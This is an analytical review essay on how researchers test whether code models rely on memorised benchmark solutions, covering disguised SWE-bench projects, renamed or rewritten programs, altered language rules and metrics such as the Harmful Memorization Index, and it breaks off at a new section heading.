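In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised entire projects from SWE-bench Verified. They first checked how much the models remembered. Human experts split each problem report into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, starting with the most general. The model had no access to the project, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts looked in the model's answer for correct details it had not yet been shown, such as the name of an affected file, the logic of the fix or actual lines from it.

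Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where a model named only an affected file or function, which is weaker evidence of memory.

The researchers then changed the tasks in four ways:

- They reworded the problem report.
- They renamed the project's own files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`, with "Query" replaced by "Ledger" throughout the project. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the real names before running them.
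- They changed the order of definitions within files that the reference fix touches.
- They rewrote the code near the fix in a different form, keeping both its behaviour and the bug.

Each model worked as an agent that could search the project, edit files and run code. The table gives its Pass@1 after each change alone and after all four together.

| Model | Original | Reworded report | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten code | All four |
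|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's fall was the largest, but it is not directly comparable with the others because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. If memory were responsible, scores would probably fall more on those tasks. The researchers could have tested this by also running Gemini on the other 200 tasks and comparing the two falls.

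Rewording the report did not change the two GPT models' scores, although both models had shown signs of remembering most of the tasks. Someone who tested only this kind of rewrite would have found them stable.

Renaming had by far the largest effect of the four changes. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it lowered the score as much as the full disguise did. The small effects of reordering and rewriting are harder to judge, because those changes covered only code related to the reference fix and left the rest of the project familiar.

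The full disguise also made the agents take more actions. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11.25 to 19.83 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 46.19 to 99.78. More than 80% of the extra actions were for finding and reading code or running small experiments, and the rest were for editing and testing. Exploration can apparently make up for some lost familiarity. On a separate set of 144 questions about other projects, DeepSeek took 43% more actions after the disguise and its average score fell by only about half a point, while GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more and lost 4.64 points.

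A Django bug illustrates the change in behaviour. Django automatically creates methods with names like `get_FOO_display()`, and the bug made it overwrite the user's own version. In the original project, the agent searched for the method's name in the directory where Django defines its models, found the faulty file at once and finished after 37 actions. In the disguised project, it listed directories, searched the source code and tests, and built a small example to reproduce the problem. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

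Knowing how Django is organised would have been enough for the agent to find the right directory from the original names, even if it did not remember the fix. The fall in scores therefore reflects both memory of particular tasks and general knowledge of a popular project. The limit of 250 actions per attempt may also have contributed, because some attempts that needed more exploration may have run out of actions before reaching a fix.

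### Nineteen solved tasks

To test whether the disguise made tasks harder in general, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

A score of 17.27% on the 110 held-out tasks means the model solved 19. On SWE-bench Verified, rewriting the tasks had lowered the same model's score from 46.8% to 35.6%, a relative fall of about 24%. The same relative fall on the held-out tasks would have meant solving 4 or 5 fewer (0.24 × 19 ≈ 4.5). The conclusion about difficulty therefore depends entirely on the model not having lost those 4 or 5 tasks.

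An agent's results vary from run to run, which could easily hide a loss of that size. If the two scores came from independent samples of tasks, chance would typically shift the difference between them by about five tasks. The variation is probably smaller because both scores came from the same tasks, but one model and 19 successes are too few to rule out that the disguise made these tasks somewhat harder.

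The number of actions is better evidence for the researchers' view. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose by only 8% on the held-out tasks, from 15.82 to 17.11 actions, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If the new names had merely been less informative, they should have caused plenty of extra searching in both sets. Chen and colleagues also found that the increase on the held-out tasks was larger in popular, long-established projects, which a model is more likely to know from training. Together, these results suggest that the disguise works largely by removing familiarity with well-known projects, though they don't show how much of that familiarity was with the particular fixes.

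Another study illustrates how hard it is to measure small effects in agents. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, ran Claude Code and Codex ten times each on 25 tasks from two Java projects, in their original form and in three rewritten forms. The rewrites changed about 900 names per task, and some also changed the control flow and the order of methods. No rewrite changed the average success score significantly, and the largest change was a gain of 2.6 points for Claude Code. Scores varied more than that when an agent repeated the same task, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

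Drăgoi concludes that in practice the agents are mostly robust, since they can read the code, run it and correct their mistakes. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could do this too, but their scores fell. The scoring may explain the difference. Drăgoi counted the share of tests that an attempt passed, and most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, many of which only check that old features still work. An agent could misunderstand a task and still pass nearly all of its tests, but a Pass@1 score would have counted that attempt as a failure. Drăgoi also chose new names that suited the code, whereas `LedgerSuite` is a strange name for a set of database queries.

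### The information in names

Programmers choose names to tell readers what code is for, so a model may do worse without them because it has lost useful information, rather than because it was relying on memorised code. In *When Names Disappear*, GPT-4o recognised a Python class as the game Minesweeper when it contained names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. Without the names, the model described line by line how the code updated a grid but never identified the game.

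On a benchmark of classes, removing the names lowered the score for GPT-4o's summaries from 87.3 to 58.7. On contest programs, where variables often already have one-letter names, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Memory need not explain either result, since a person who had never seen the code would also find the purpose of a class harder to guess without its name.

Predicting a program's output is a better test, because the names in the code don't affect it. The researchers tried several ways of changing the names in 96 contest programs. "Ambiguous" names were strings of characters that are hard to tell apart. "Misleading" names suggested the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The table gives Pass@1, averaged over five runs.

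| Model | Original names | Ambiguous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

Ambiguous names lowered scores much more than misleading names did for all four models. GPT-4o's score fell by 14.2 points with ambiguous names and by 0.6 points with misleading ones. Both kinds of renaming remove the original names, so if those names worked as "access keys" to memorised answers, as the paper suggests, the two falls should be similar. Most of the larger fall must therefore have another cause, most likely that models easily confuse one string of near-identical characters with another.

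The researchers did find some evidence of memory in a separate experiment. They gave the programs new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the published dataset, and counted how often a model still gave the published output. On the contest programs, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, five times with ambiguous names and twice with misleading ones, so names seem to help it recall old answers. But misleading names hardly changed its accuracy on the original inputs, even though they nearly eliminated these recalled answers. Recall through names therefore seems to have contributed little to GPT-4o's score on these programs.

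Renaming caused most of the fall in the disguised projects. A name like `LedgerSuite` removes a cue that might trigger memory, but it also replaces an informative word with an irrelevant one. De Koning and colleagues used synonyms, which keep most of the information, and found that renaming alone seldom hurt. Lost information may therefore explain much of the damage in other studies, but it may also be that synonyms are too close to the original names to interfere with recall. Researchers could test these explanations by giving both familiar and held-out projects new names that are as informative as the old ones but share no words with them.

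### Rewrites that change the program

A score may also fall because the rewritten program no longer does the same thing as the original. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) tried to reuse 39 kinds of rewrite that four earlier publications had presented as meaning-preserving. They applied the rewrites to C and C++ functions and examined up to 20 results of each kind by hand. For 23 of the 39 kinds, they found at least one result that changed the program's meaning.

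One of these rewrites moves the declaration of a variable into the loop that uses it:

```c
// Before
unsigned i;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();

// After
for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();
```

In the rewritten version, `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop refers to an undefined variable. The rewrite is harmless in a function with one loop, which may be why its designers missed the problem.

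Hort and colleagues rejected 23 of 39 kinds of rewrite, but a single bad result was enough for rejection, so the figure doesn't mean that most rewritten programs in the literature are faulty. Some of the rewrites had worked on the code they were designed for, and the errors often came from unusual cases in the new dataset, such as functions containing assembly code. Even so, researchers can't assume a rewrite is safe just because an earlier paper used it.

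Even rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop can change what a program does. In a C or Java `for` loop, `continue` skips the rest of the current pass but still moves the counter forward. If a careless rewrite puts `i++` at the end of a `while` loop, `continue` skips that too, and the program may run forever. A model that then fails to repair the function, or predicts the output of the original, would seem to have relied on memory.

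Chen and colleagues guarded against such errors by running each project's tests after they reordered or rewrote its code. They kept a version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. De Koning and colleagues relied on unit tests of their rewriting tool and on manual inspection. Both precautions should catch obvious errors but may miss some subtle ones.

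Comparing the fall in scores on familiar tasks with the fall on held-out tasks, which the model has not seen, gives some further protection against faulty rewrites. A faulty rewrite lowers a model's score whether or not the model has seen the original, so if faults are equally common in both sets, subtracting one fall from the other cancels their effect. Faults may be more common in one set if the familiar tasks come from older projects with different coding conventions. Researchers would therefore need to check a sample of rewrites from each set and report how many they rejected.

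## Whether models change their answers when the meaning changes

When a rewrite preserves meaning, a model's answer should stay the same. A model can achieve this by working out what each version does, or by ignoring whatever changed. Suppose a model assumes that any short loop containing `% 2` sums the even numbers. It will look consistent on `sum_even` and its rewrites. But if someone changes `n % 2 == 0` to `n % 2 == 1`, it will still predict 6 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, although the right answer is now 4.

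A test of stability therefore needs to be paired with one in which the right answer changes. Changing a task from summing even numbers to summing odd numbers may not show whether a model understands it, because both are common exercises and the model may have stored both solutions. The function's name is misleading if it stays `sum_even` after the edit, and it gives the answer away if it becomes `sum_odd`.

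### Stability and sensitivity together

*An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMPICA, which measures both properties on the same programs. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and MagicCoder). Each model first wrote Java and Python programs for the tasks in HumanEval. The researchers then edited each model's own programs, so that it would not fail just because the code was unfamiliar.

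Four kinds of edit preserved the meaning: exchanging `for` and `while` loops, swapping the branches of an `if` statement, renaming variables and reordering parameters. Four others changed it: negating a condition, removing a condition, replacing an arithmetic operator and deleting the line that defines a variable. The model had to summarise each program, suggest a name for it or predict its output. If *o* is the answer for the original program and *o*′ the answer for the edited one, then

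robustness = average of sim(*o*, *o*′) over the meaning-preserving rewrites,

sensitivity = 1 − average of sim(*o*, *o*′) over the meaning-changing edits.

For predicted outputs, sim is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. The models gave equal predictions for 64% of the pairs with the same meaning and different predictions for 47% of the pairs with different meanings. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models are better at keeping their answers when the meaning stays the same than at changing them when it changes.

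A model that never changed its answer would have perfect robustness and no sensitivity, so the two figures are most useful together. The table expresses both as the amount the answers changed, averaged over the four models and two languages.

| Task | Change after a meaning-preserving rewrite | Change after a meaning-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the program | 10% | 10% |
| Suggest a name | 45% | 57% |
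| Predict the output | 36% | 47% |

The predicted outputs changed only 11 percentage points more often when the meaning changed than when it didn't. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder changed its prediction for 38% of programs after the researchers renamed the variables, and for the same share after they negated a condition. Versions of DeepSeek-Coder from 1.3 to 33 billion parameters had similar scores.

The result for summaries is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The figures measure how different two summaries are in meaning, according to another language model. That model would probably rate "returns the sum of the even numbers" and "returns the sum of the odd numbers" as very similar, although each could be correct for its own version of the code. Some of the summaries were wrong, though. When the researchers negated the conditions in a function that checks for prime numbers, the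 function returned false for every number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama described it in much the same way as before.

The output predictions have a different weakness, which is that an edit can change a program without changing its output on a particular input. For example, `sum_even` and `sum_odd` both return 4 for the list `[3, 2, 1, 2]`. The paper does not mention limiting the tests to inputs on which the outputs differed. Some of the unchanged predictions may therefore have been right, so a sensitivity of 47% does not mean that the models were wrong 53% of the time.

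### Codex and the altered exercises

Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, found a cruder failure in Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. They gave it 115 Python exercises from HackerRank, a website where programmers practise and compete. Codex solved 111 without examples in the prompt and the other four with a few.

The researchers then altered 20 of the exercises so that each required a different program. Codex failed 17, often by returning the solution to the original exercise. One exercise was to add up the elements in a set. When the researchers asked for the product instead, Codex still wrote a program for the sum. A product is hardly more difficult to program than a sum, so difficulty is unlikely to explain this failure.

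Another experiment is stronger evidence that Codex had stored the solutions. In 88 of the exercises, the opening sentence did not state what the program should do, yet Codex wrote complete and correct solutions to 33 of them from that sentence alone. One such sentence said only that a Dr John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark and read its input in the format HackerRank required, though it could not have worked out either detail from the sentence.

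Codex also had trouble with altered tasks from HumanEval, which OpenAI had kept out of its training data. It wrote a correct function for the logical operation XOR but failed when Karmakar and D'Ambros asked for the less common NAND or XNOR. A model can therefore fail to adapt even if it has never seen the benchmark, perhaps because one version of a task is much more common in published code than another.

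### Python that counts from one

A test can also keep a program the same and change the rules of its language. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) told models that some programs were in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers the positions in a list or text from one instead of zero. For example, `"qrstu"[4]` is `u` in Python but `t` in ThonPy.

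Under the new rule, the `for` and `while` versions of `sum_even` are no longer equivalent. The `for` version never refers to a position, so it works in ThonPy. The `while` version starts by reading `numbers[0]`, which does not exist there. A model that had only learned to treat the two loops as interchangeable would be right in Python but wrong in ThonPy.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on HumanEval tasks in both languages, asking them to write programs and to predict the output of existing ones. For the predictions, the researchers removed the task description and replaced the function's name with `function`, since both described what the program did in Python. They counted only tests whose correct answers differed between the two languages. They also used simple expressions like the one above to check that a model had grasped the rule.

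The models consistently did worse in ThonPy than in Python. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks across the study's tasks, so it had not simply missed the instructions. However, models that did better under ordinary rules usually did better under altered ones too. Wu and colleagues take these results as a sign that models have some general skill but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual rules.

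### The Harmful Memorization Index

A model may fail an altered task because it repeats the old solution or because it cannot solve the new task, and counting failures does not distinguish the two. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* tries to separate them by treating reuse of code as harmful only if the model can solve the original task, fails after a small change in its meaning, and answers the changed task with code that still resembles the original solution.

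GPT-5 makes each altered task from the original task and its reference solution. It changes one core piece of logic in the solution and keeps the function's inputs the same. It then rewords the task description as little as possible to match the new code. For example, one original task is to convert a number to binary, so that 8 gives `1000`. The altered task is to return the same digits in reverse, so that 8 gives `0001`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original task but failed the altered one.

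The researchers altered each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark. To check the altered tasks, they had GPT-5 judge whether each description matched its solution and whether the difficulty had stayed about the same, and they ran the new solutions against new tests. Four experienced programmers then reviewed every pair without seeing the models' results, and any pair without majority approval went back for another attempt. In MBPP+, the programmers rated 91% of the altered tasks as about equally difficult, 5% as easier and 4% as harder. In BigCodeBench, the shares were 79%, 10% and 11%.

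The Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) multiplies two quantities. The first is the similarity between the model's answers to the altered tasks and the original solutions. For each task *i*,

*S*ᵢ = (ASTᵢ + Editᵢ) / 2,

where ASTᵢ compares the syntax trees of the two programs and Editᵢ compares their text, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Sim is the average of *S*ᵢ over all the altered tasks. The second quantity is the relative accuracy drop:

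RAD = max(0, 1 − accuracy on altered tasks / accuracy on original tasks).

The index is then

HMI = Sim × RAD.

On BigCodeBench, Llama-3.1-8B solved 351 of the original tasks (30.79%) and 195 of the altered ones, a relative drop of 1 − 195/351 = 0.4444. Its average similarity was 0.2132, so its index was 0.2132 × 0.4444 = 0.0947. The index would have been zero if the model had solved as many altered tasks as original ones, however much its code resembled the old solutions.

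The index multiplies two averages, so it can be high even if no single answer is both wrong and similar to an old solution. Suppose a model solves all ten original tasks. After the edits, it solves five with code that has a similarity of 0.8 to the old solutions, and fails the other five with code that has nothing in common with them. Then Sim is 0.4, RAD is 0.5 and HMI is 0.2, although the model never repeated an old solution by mistake. The paper therefore also reports a version that multiplies similarity by failure for each task and then averages the results, which would give zero in this example.

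The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open models from 2024. It includes a control in which the researchers reworded the tasks without changing their meaning.

| Benchmark | Model size | Original | Reworded | Meaning changed | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 1.5B | 57.67% | 59.52% | 45.50% | 0.0600 |
| MBPP+ | 7B | 68.52% | 69.05% | 62.70% | 0.0240 |
| MBPP+ | 32B | 75.13% | 75.93% | 77.25% | 0.0000 |
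| BigCodeBench | 1.5B | 22.81% | 23.60% | 9.56% | 0.1444 |
| BigCodeBench | 7B | 37.98% | 34.65% | 19.65% | 0.1296 |
| BigCodeBench | 32B | 44.04% | 40.70% | 27.02% | 0.1143 |

On the easier benchmark, the index fell to zero for the largest model, which did slightly better on the altered tasks than on the originals. On BigCodeBench, it stayed above 0.08 at every model size with a reported value. So larger models were not more prone to this kind of failure, though earlier studies had often found that larger models memorise more text verbatim.

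Testing only for stability can miss large drops in score. On BigCodeBench, rewording the tasks lowered the 32B model's score by about three points, while the control, which changed their meaning, lowered it by 17.

Some of the 17 points may come from the tests. For MBPP+, the researchers kept the original test inputs and ran the altered solutions to get new expected outputs. For BigCodeBench, they created new tests, which could be stricter or contain errors. The control does not rule this out, because the reworded tasks kept the original tests.

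The similarity half of the index is harder to defend, because high similarity does not show that a model repeated the original solution. The right answer to a slightly altered task is normally a slightly altered program, so a model that adapts perfectly will still write code close to the original, just as `sum_odd` is close to `sum_even`. The average similarities were also quite low. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.21, which means its typical answer had little in common with the original solution, so many of its failures were probably not repetitions of it.

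This weakness affects the paper's comparison of two kinds of training. The researchers trained models on four fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the remaining 228 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning used the reference solutions as examples, while reinforcement learning, using PPO, rewarded programs that passed all the tests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B as numbers of tasks, converted from the paper's percentages.

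| Training | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Similarity | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 37 | 0.1922 | 0.0717 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63 | 35 | 0.4087 | 0.1816 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61 | 39 | 0.2223 | 0.0801 |

Supervised fine-tuning more than doubled the index, while reinforcement learning barely changed it. Two Qwen2.5 models showed a similar contrast. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning balances accuracy and harmful memorisation better, which may be true. But the fine-tuned Llama model solved only two fewer altered tasks than the untrained one, and most of the rise in its index came from similarity, which was bound to increase in a model trained to write reference solutions. The three models differ by at most four tasks in either column, too few to show which kind of training makes a model adapt better.

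The paper warns that the index does not establish whether a task or its solution was in a model's training data. In the fine-tuning experiment, for example, the index rose on tasks that the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning. A value can also be high because a model has a more general difficulty adapting to altered requirements. "Harmful memorization" therefore describes a pattern of behaviour, and the index alone cannot identify its cause.

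### Reversion to the original program

A more direct test is to check whether a model's wrong answer would have been right for the original program. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, asked models to predict the outputs of original and edited programs, and used the term "reversion" for cases where a model gave the output of the version it was not shown. For `sum_odd` and the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, an answer of 6 would be a reversion to `sum_even`, while 5 would be an ordinary mistake.

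Each edit changed one small element, such as `+` to `-`, `<` to `<=` or `1` to `0`. The researchers kept an edited program only if it ran without error and gave a different output from the original on the chosen input. This avoids the problem with EMPICA's output predictions. If several edited programs qualified, they chose the one that ran the set of lines most similar to the original's, to keep its complexity about the same.

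They applied the edits to more and less familiar programs. One set contained 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching. GPT-4o proposed most of these functions and wrote the code for all of them. Another set contained 100 list programs that were assembled at random from a small set of operations and that the models are very unlikely to have seen. The table covers five of the ten models. The reversion rates exclude programs that return true or false, because any wrong answer to those would count as a reversion.

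| Model | Common: original | Common: edited | Common: reversion after edit | Random: original | Random: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

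The first three models did much worse on the edited versions of common functions than on the originals, and most of their mistakes were reversions. The same kinds of edit had almost no effect on their accuracy with the random programs. GPT-4o predicted the outputs of edited random programs more accurately than those of edited common functions, 93.5% against 80.1%. Familiarity with a function seems to have made these older models more likely to get an edited version wrong.

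A model may revert to the usual answer because of a function's name, not because it recalled a particular text. The common functions had descriptive names, which the edits did not change. A model could use the name `binary_search` to give the usual result of a binary search without having stored that program. The random programs had uninformative names, which could not mislead a model in this way.

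A third set contained solutions to programming contests, some written before the models' training data ended and some after. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 77.9% after edits to the older programs and from 89.4% to 79.6% after edits to the newer ones. It reverted on 12.2% of the older edited programs and 8.6% of the newer ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that new code still contains old patterns, so a model can fall back on what usually happens in such code even if it has never seen the program.

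In a further experiment, the models saw both versions of a program and chose the one they were more confident about, with no mention of edits in the prompt. With the common functions, o3-mini chose the original in 97.4% of cases. With the random programs, it chose each version about equally often. It could evidently still recognise the usual version of a common function, although it predicted the outputs of both versions almost perfectly.

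o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, and the leading models are now far more capable. Three leading models of 2026 also coped well with Anthropic's edited chart questions, though those did not involve code. The programs in Yang and colleagues' study were also short, with contest solutions of at most 800 characters, and a model that never reverts on a short function might still do so in a large project.

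### Familiar symbols with new meanings

PLSemanticsBench changes the rules more thoroughly than ThonPy did. The model receives the formal rules of a small C-like language and must apply them to predict the final values of the variables, name the rules that each step uses, or write out the whole execution. In some versions, the rules give familiar symbols new meanings or replace the symbols with unfamiliar ones. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* that models struggled with all three tasks.

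Long answers give a model many chances to make a mistake, so Marinov and colleagues used the same language for a simpler task. The model receives the rules and a program, and must say whether the program is valid and, if not, which rule it breaks. The researchers made five faulty programs from each of 491 valid ones. Each faulty program had one error: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo (remainder) operation with zero, or an undeclared variable.

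They then altered the language in two ways. The first swapped the meanings of pairs of operators, so that `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division. The second replaced the operators, and keywords such as `while` and `break`, with unfamiliar symbols such as `★`. They rewrote the programs to match, so the right verdicts stayed the same. They tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the three strongest models on short programs adapted by people, with the rules in one of two notations.

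| Model | Usual symbols | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99% | 81% | 72% |

The models scored around 80% with exchanged meanings, but a model that ignored the exchange could score about the same. After the exchange, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero, but a model that still reads `*` as multiplication would find no error. It would miss the division errors, which make up a sixth of the programs, but could still recognise a misplaced `break` or an undeclared variable, so its score would fall by about 17 points. The three models' scores fell by 18 to 22 points, and by 19 to 27 in the other notation. The overall scores do not prove that the models ignored the new meanings, but accuracy on division by zero did fall, which Marinov and colleagues attribute to the models' experience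 with ordinary division.

Models handled exchanged meanings less well in longer programs. On randomly generated programs with a median length of 786 lines, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 89% with the usual symbols and 58% when their meanings were exchanged.

### Habit or extra effort

People also find unusual rules hard. A Python programmer who switches to R, where positions start at one, will probably make mistakes for a while, but we wouldn't conclude that the programmer doesn't understand lists. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under altered rules if they had little time, but expect that they could adapt with enough time to think and revise. They did not test this expectation. They also concede that it may be impossible to match the difficulty of the original and altered tasks exactly. In arithmetic, for instance, base 11 has one more digit than base 10, while numbers in base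 9 tend to be longer.

This objection combines two explanations that predict different mistakes. If altered rules just require more effort, a model should make all sorts of errors, even on unfamiliar programs. If the model is following a habit, it should tend to give the answer that would have been right under the usual rules, mainly on familiar programs.

Yang and colleagues' results for the older models fit an explanation based on habit much better. When these models made mistakes on the edited common functions, they mostly gave the answers that were correct before the edits, and the edits barely lowered their accuracy on random programs. The arithmetic results in Wu and colleagues' study also suggest that habit plays a role. The models added numbers more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to the usual base 10.

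DeepSeek-Qwen 32B and Ministral 3 14B did better with new symbols than with exchanged meanings, presumably because a symbol like `★` has no old meaning to interfere. Most of the other models did worse with new symbols. Across all the models, the median drop on the short programs was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with exchanged meanings. The version with new symbols changed more of the language, so it should have been harder. For the weaker models, the difficulty of learning unfamiliar symbols may have mattered more than interference from the old meanings.

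A model that answers from habit may still be able to work out the right answer, so it matters whether it does better with more opportunity to reason. In arithmetic, Wu and colleagues found that up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and less familiar bases, but the gap remained substantial for most of those bases. In the study of edited programs, QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, reverted on 3.0% of the edited common functions. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size from the same developer, reverted on 26.1%, although its prompt also asked it to reason step by step. The models differ in both their training and how long they reason, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences explains the result.

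## Whether correct answers come from following the program

A model that adapts when an edit changes what a program does hasn't simply repeated an old answer, but it may have guessed or recognised the edited function too. How it reached the answer matters because each method leads to different mistakes on the next program. A model that follows the code should handle a function it has never seen, while one that relies on the function's name may not.

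To follow `sum_even` on `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, a reader keeps track of `n` and `total` through four passes of the loop:

| Pass | `n` | `n % 2` | `total` after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

A model could answer 6 without doing any of this. It might pick out 2 and 4 and add them because the function is named `sum_even`. It might mistake the function for one that adds every second number in the list, which here also gives 2 + 4. Or it might guess, which works half the time if a function returns only true or false.

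Some recent benchmarks therefore check the steps as well as the result. *CoRE* (2026) adds about four questions per problem on intermediate values, and *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests predictions of a program's state at two checkpoints. Such questions expose many guesses, but the choice of input still matters. The mistaken rule about every second number gives the same totals as the table. A list such as `[2, 1, 4, 3]` would reveal the mistake, because the rule gives 4 instead of 6.

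### New inputs for published programs

New inputs also make it harder for a model to rely on memory. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* tested 14 models on 684 short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark for predicting outputs, using each function's published input and ten new ones. A model may have seen the published output in training, but probably not the outputs for the new inputs.

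| Model | Published input | New inputs | All ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's result is hard to explain unless the model works out the outputs from the code. GPT-5.2 got all ten inputs right for 56.1% of the functions, which the paper treats as a worrying sign. If its errors had fallen evenly across the functions, that figure would have been only about 10% (0.796¹⁰ ≈ 0.10), so the model was evidently reliable on more than half of the functions and weak on the rest.

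GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the published inputs is harder to explain. The score fell to about 76% when the researchers renamed the variables or restructured the code, and also when they changed only the prompt, using a longer one that told the model to consider types and errors. The model may have memorized the benchmark's exact text, including its standard prompt, which would explain why every change lowered its score. Different settings between runs could also explain the drops, and the paper tests neither possibility.

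Across the 14 models, accuracy fell from 58.5% on runs with at most one decision (such as whether to enter an `if` block) to 33.7% on runs with more than 27. This fits the idea that models trace programs and sometimes make mistakes, since the length of a run wouldn't affect a model that recalled a stored answer. But programs with long runs may also be harder in other ways, and Gemini 3 Pro did not get worse on long runs.

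### Right answers with flawed reasoning

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) examined the explanations that models gave for their predictions. They tested six open models with at most 8 billion parameters on 479 contest programs from LiveCodeBench and the 800 functions in CRUXEval. Human experts judged whether the reasoning behind each correct LiveCodeBench prediction was sound.

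| Model | Correct predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning | Correct but flawed, as a share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 41.1% | 60.9% | 25.0% |
| Mistral | 32.0% | 49.7% | 15.9% |
| GraniteCode | 34.0% | 42.3% | 14.4% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 16.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0% | 12.8% | 7.9% |

The sixth model, CodeGemma, also reasoned badly in about half of its correct predictions. People are most likely to quote the 61% figure for Llama 3.2, but that model is the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, and the only one without special training on code.

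The procedure may also have encouraged guessing. Four of the models, including Llama 3.2, could try again after a wrong answer, for up to five rounds. If a function returns true or false, a model that learns its first answer was wrong can get the second right without reading the code. Mistral and SemCoder had only one attempt, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of the other four.

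The researchers also rewrote the programs in five ways. They renamed variables, mirrored comparisons (`0 == n % 2`), swapped the branches of `if` statements and turned `for` loops into `while` loops. In the fifth rewrite, partial loop unrolling, they moved the last one or two passes of a loop into separate code after it.

Average scores changed little across the rewrites because gains on some programs offset losses on others. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 62% on the original LiveCodeBench programs and between 55% and 62% on each rewritten set. But it was right about at least one version of 93.1% of the programs, so for 31.1% of all programs it failed on the original and succeeded on at least one rewrite.

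Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the models depend on syntax. That is probably part of the explanation, but their measure also gives a model up to ten extra chances to answer correctly, one for each rewritten version of a program. A model whose answers vary a little at random would also gain from ten more attempts at the original. Repeating the original prompt the same number of times would separate the two effects.

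### Whether written reasoning records the computation

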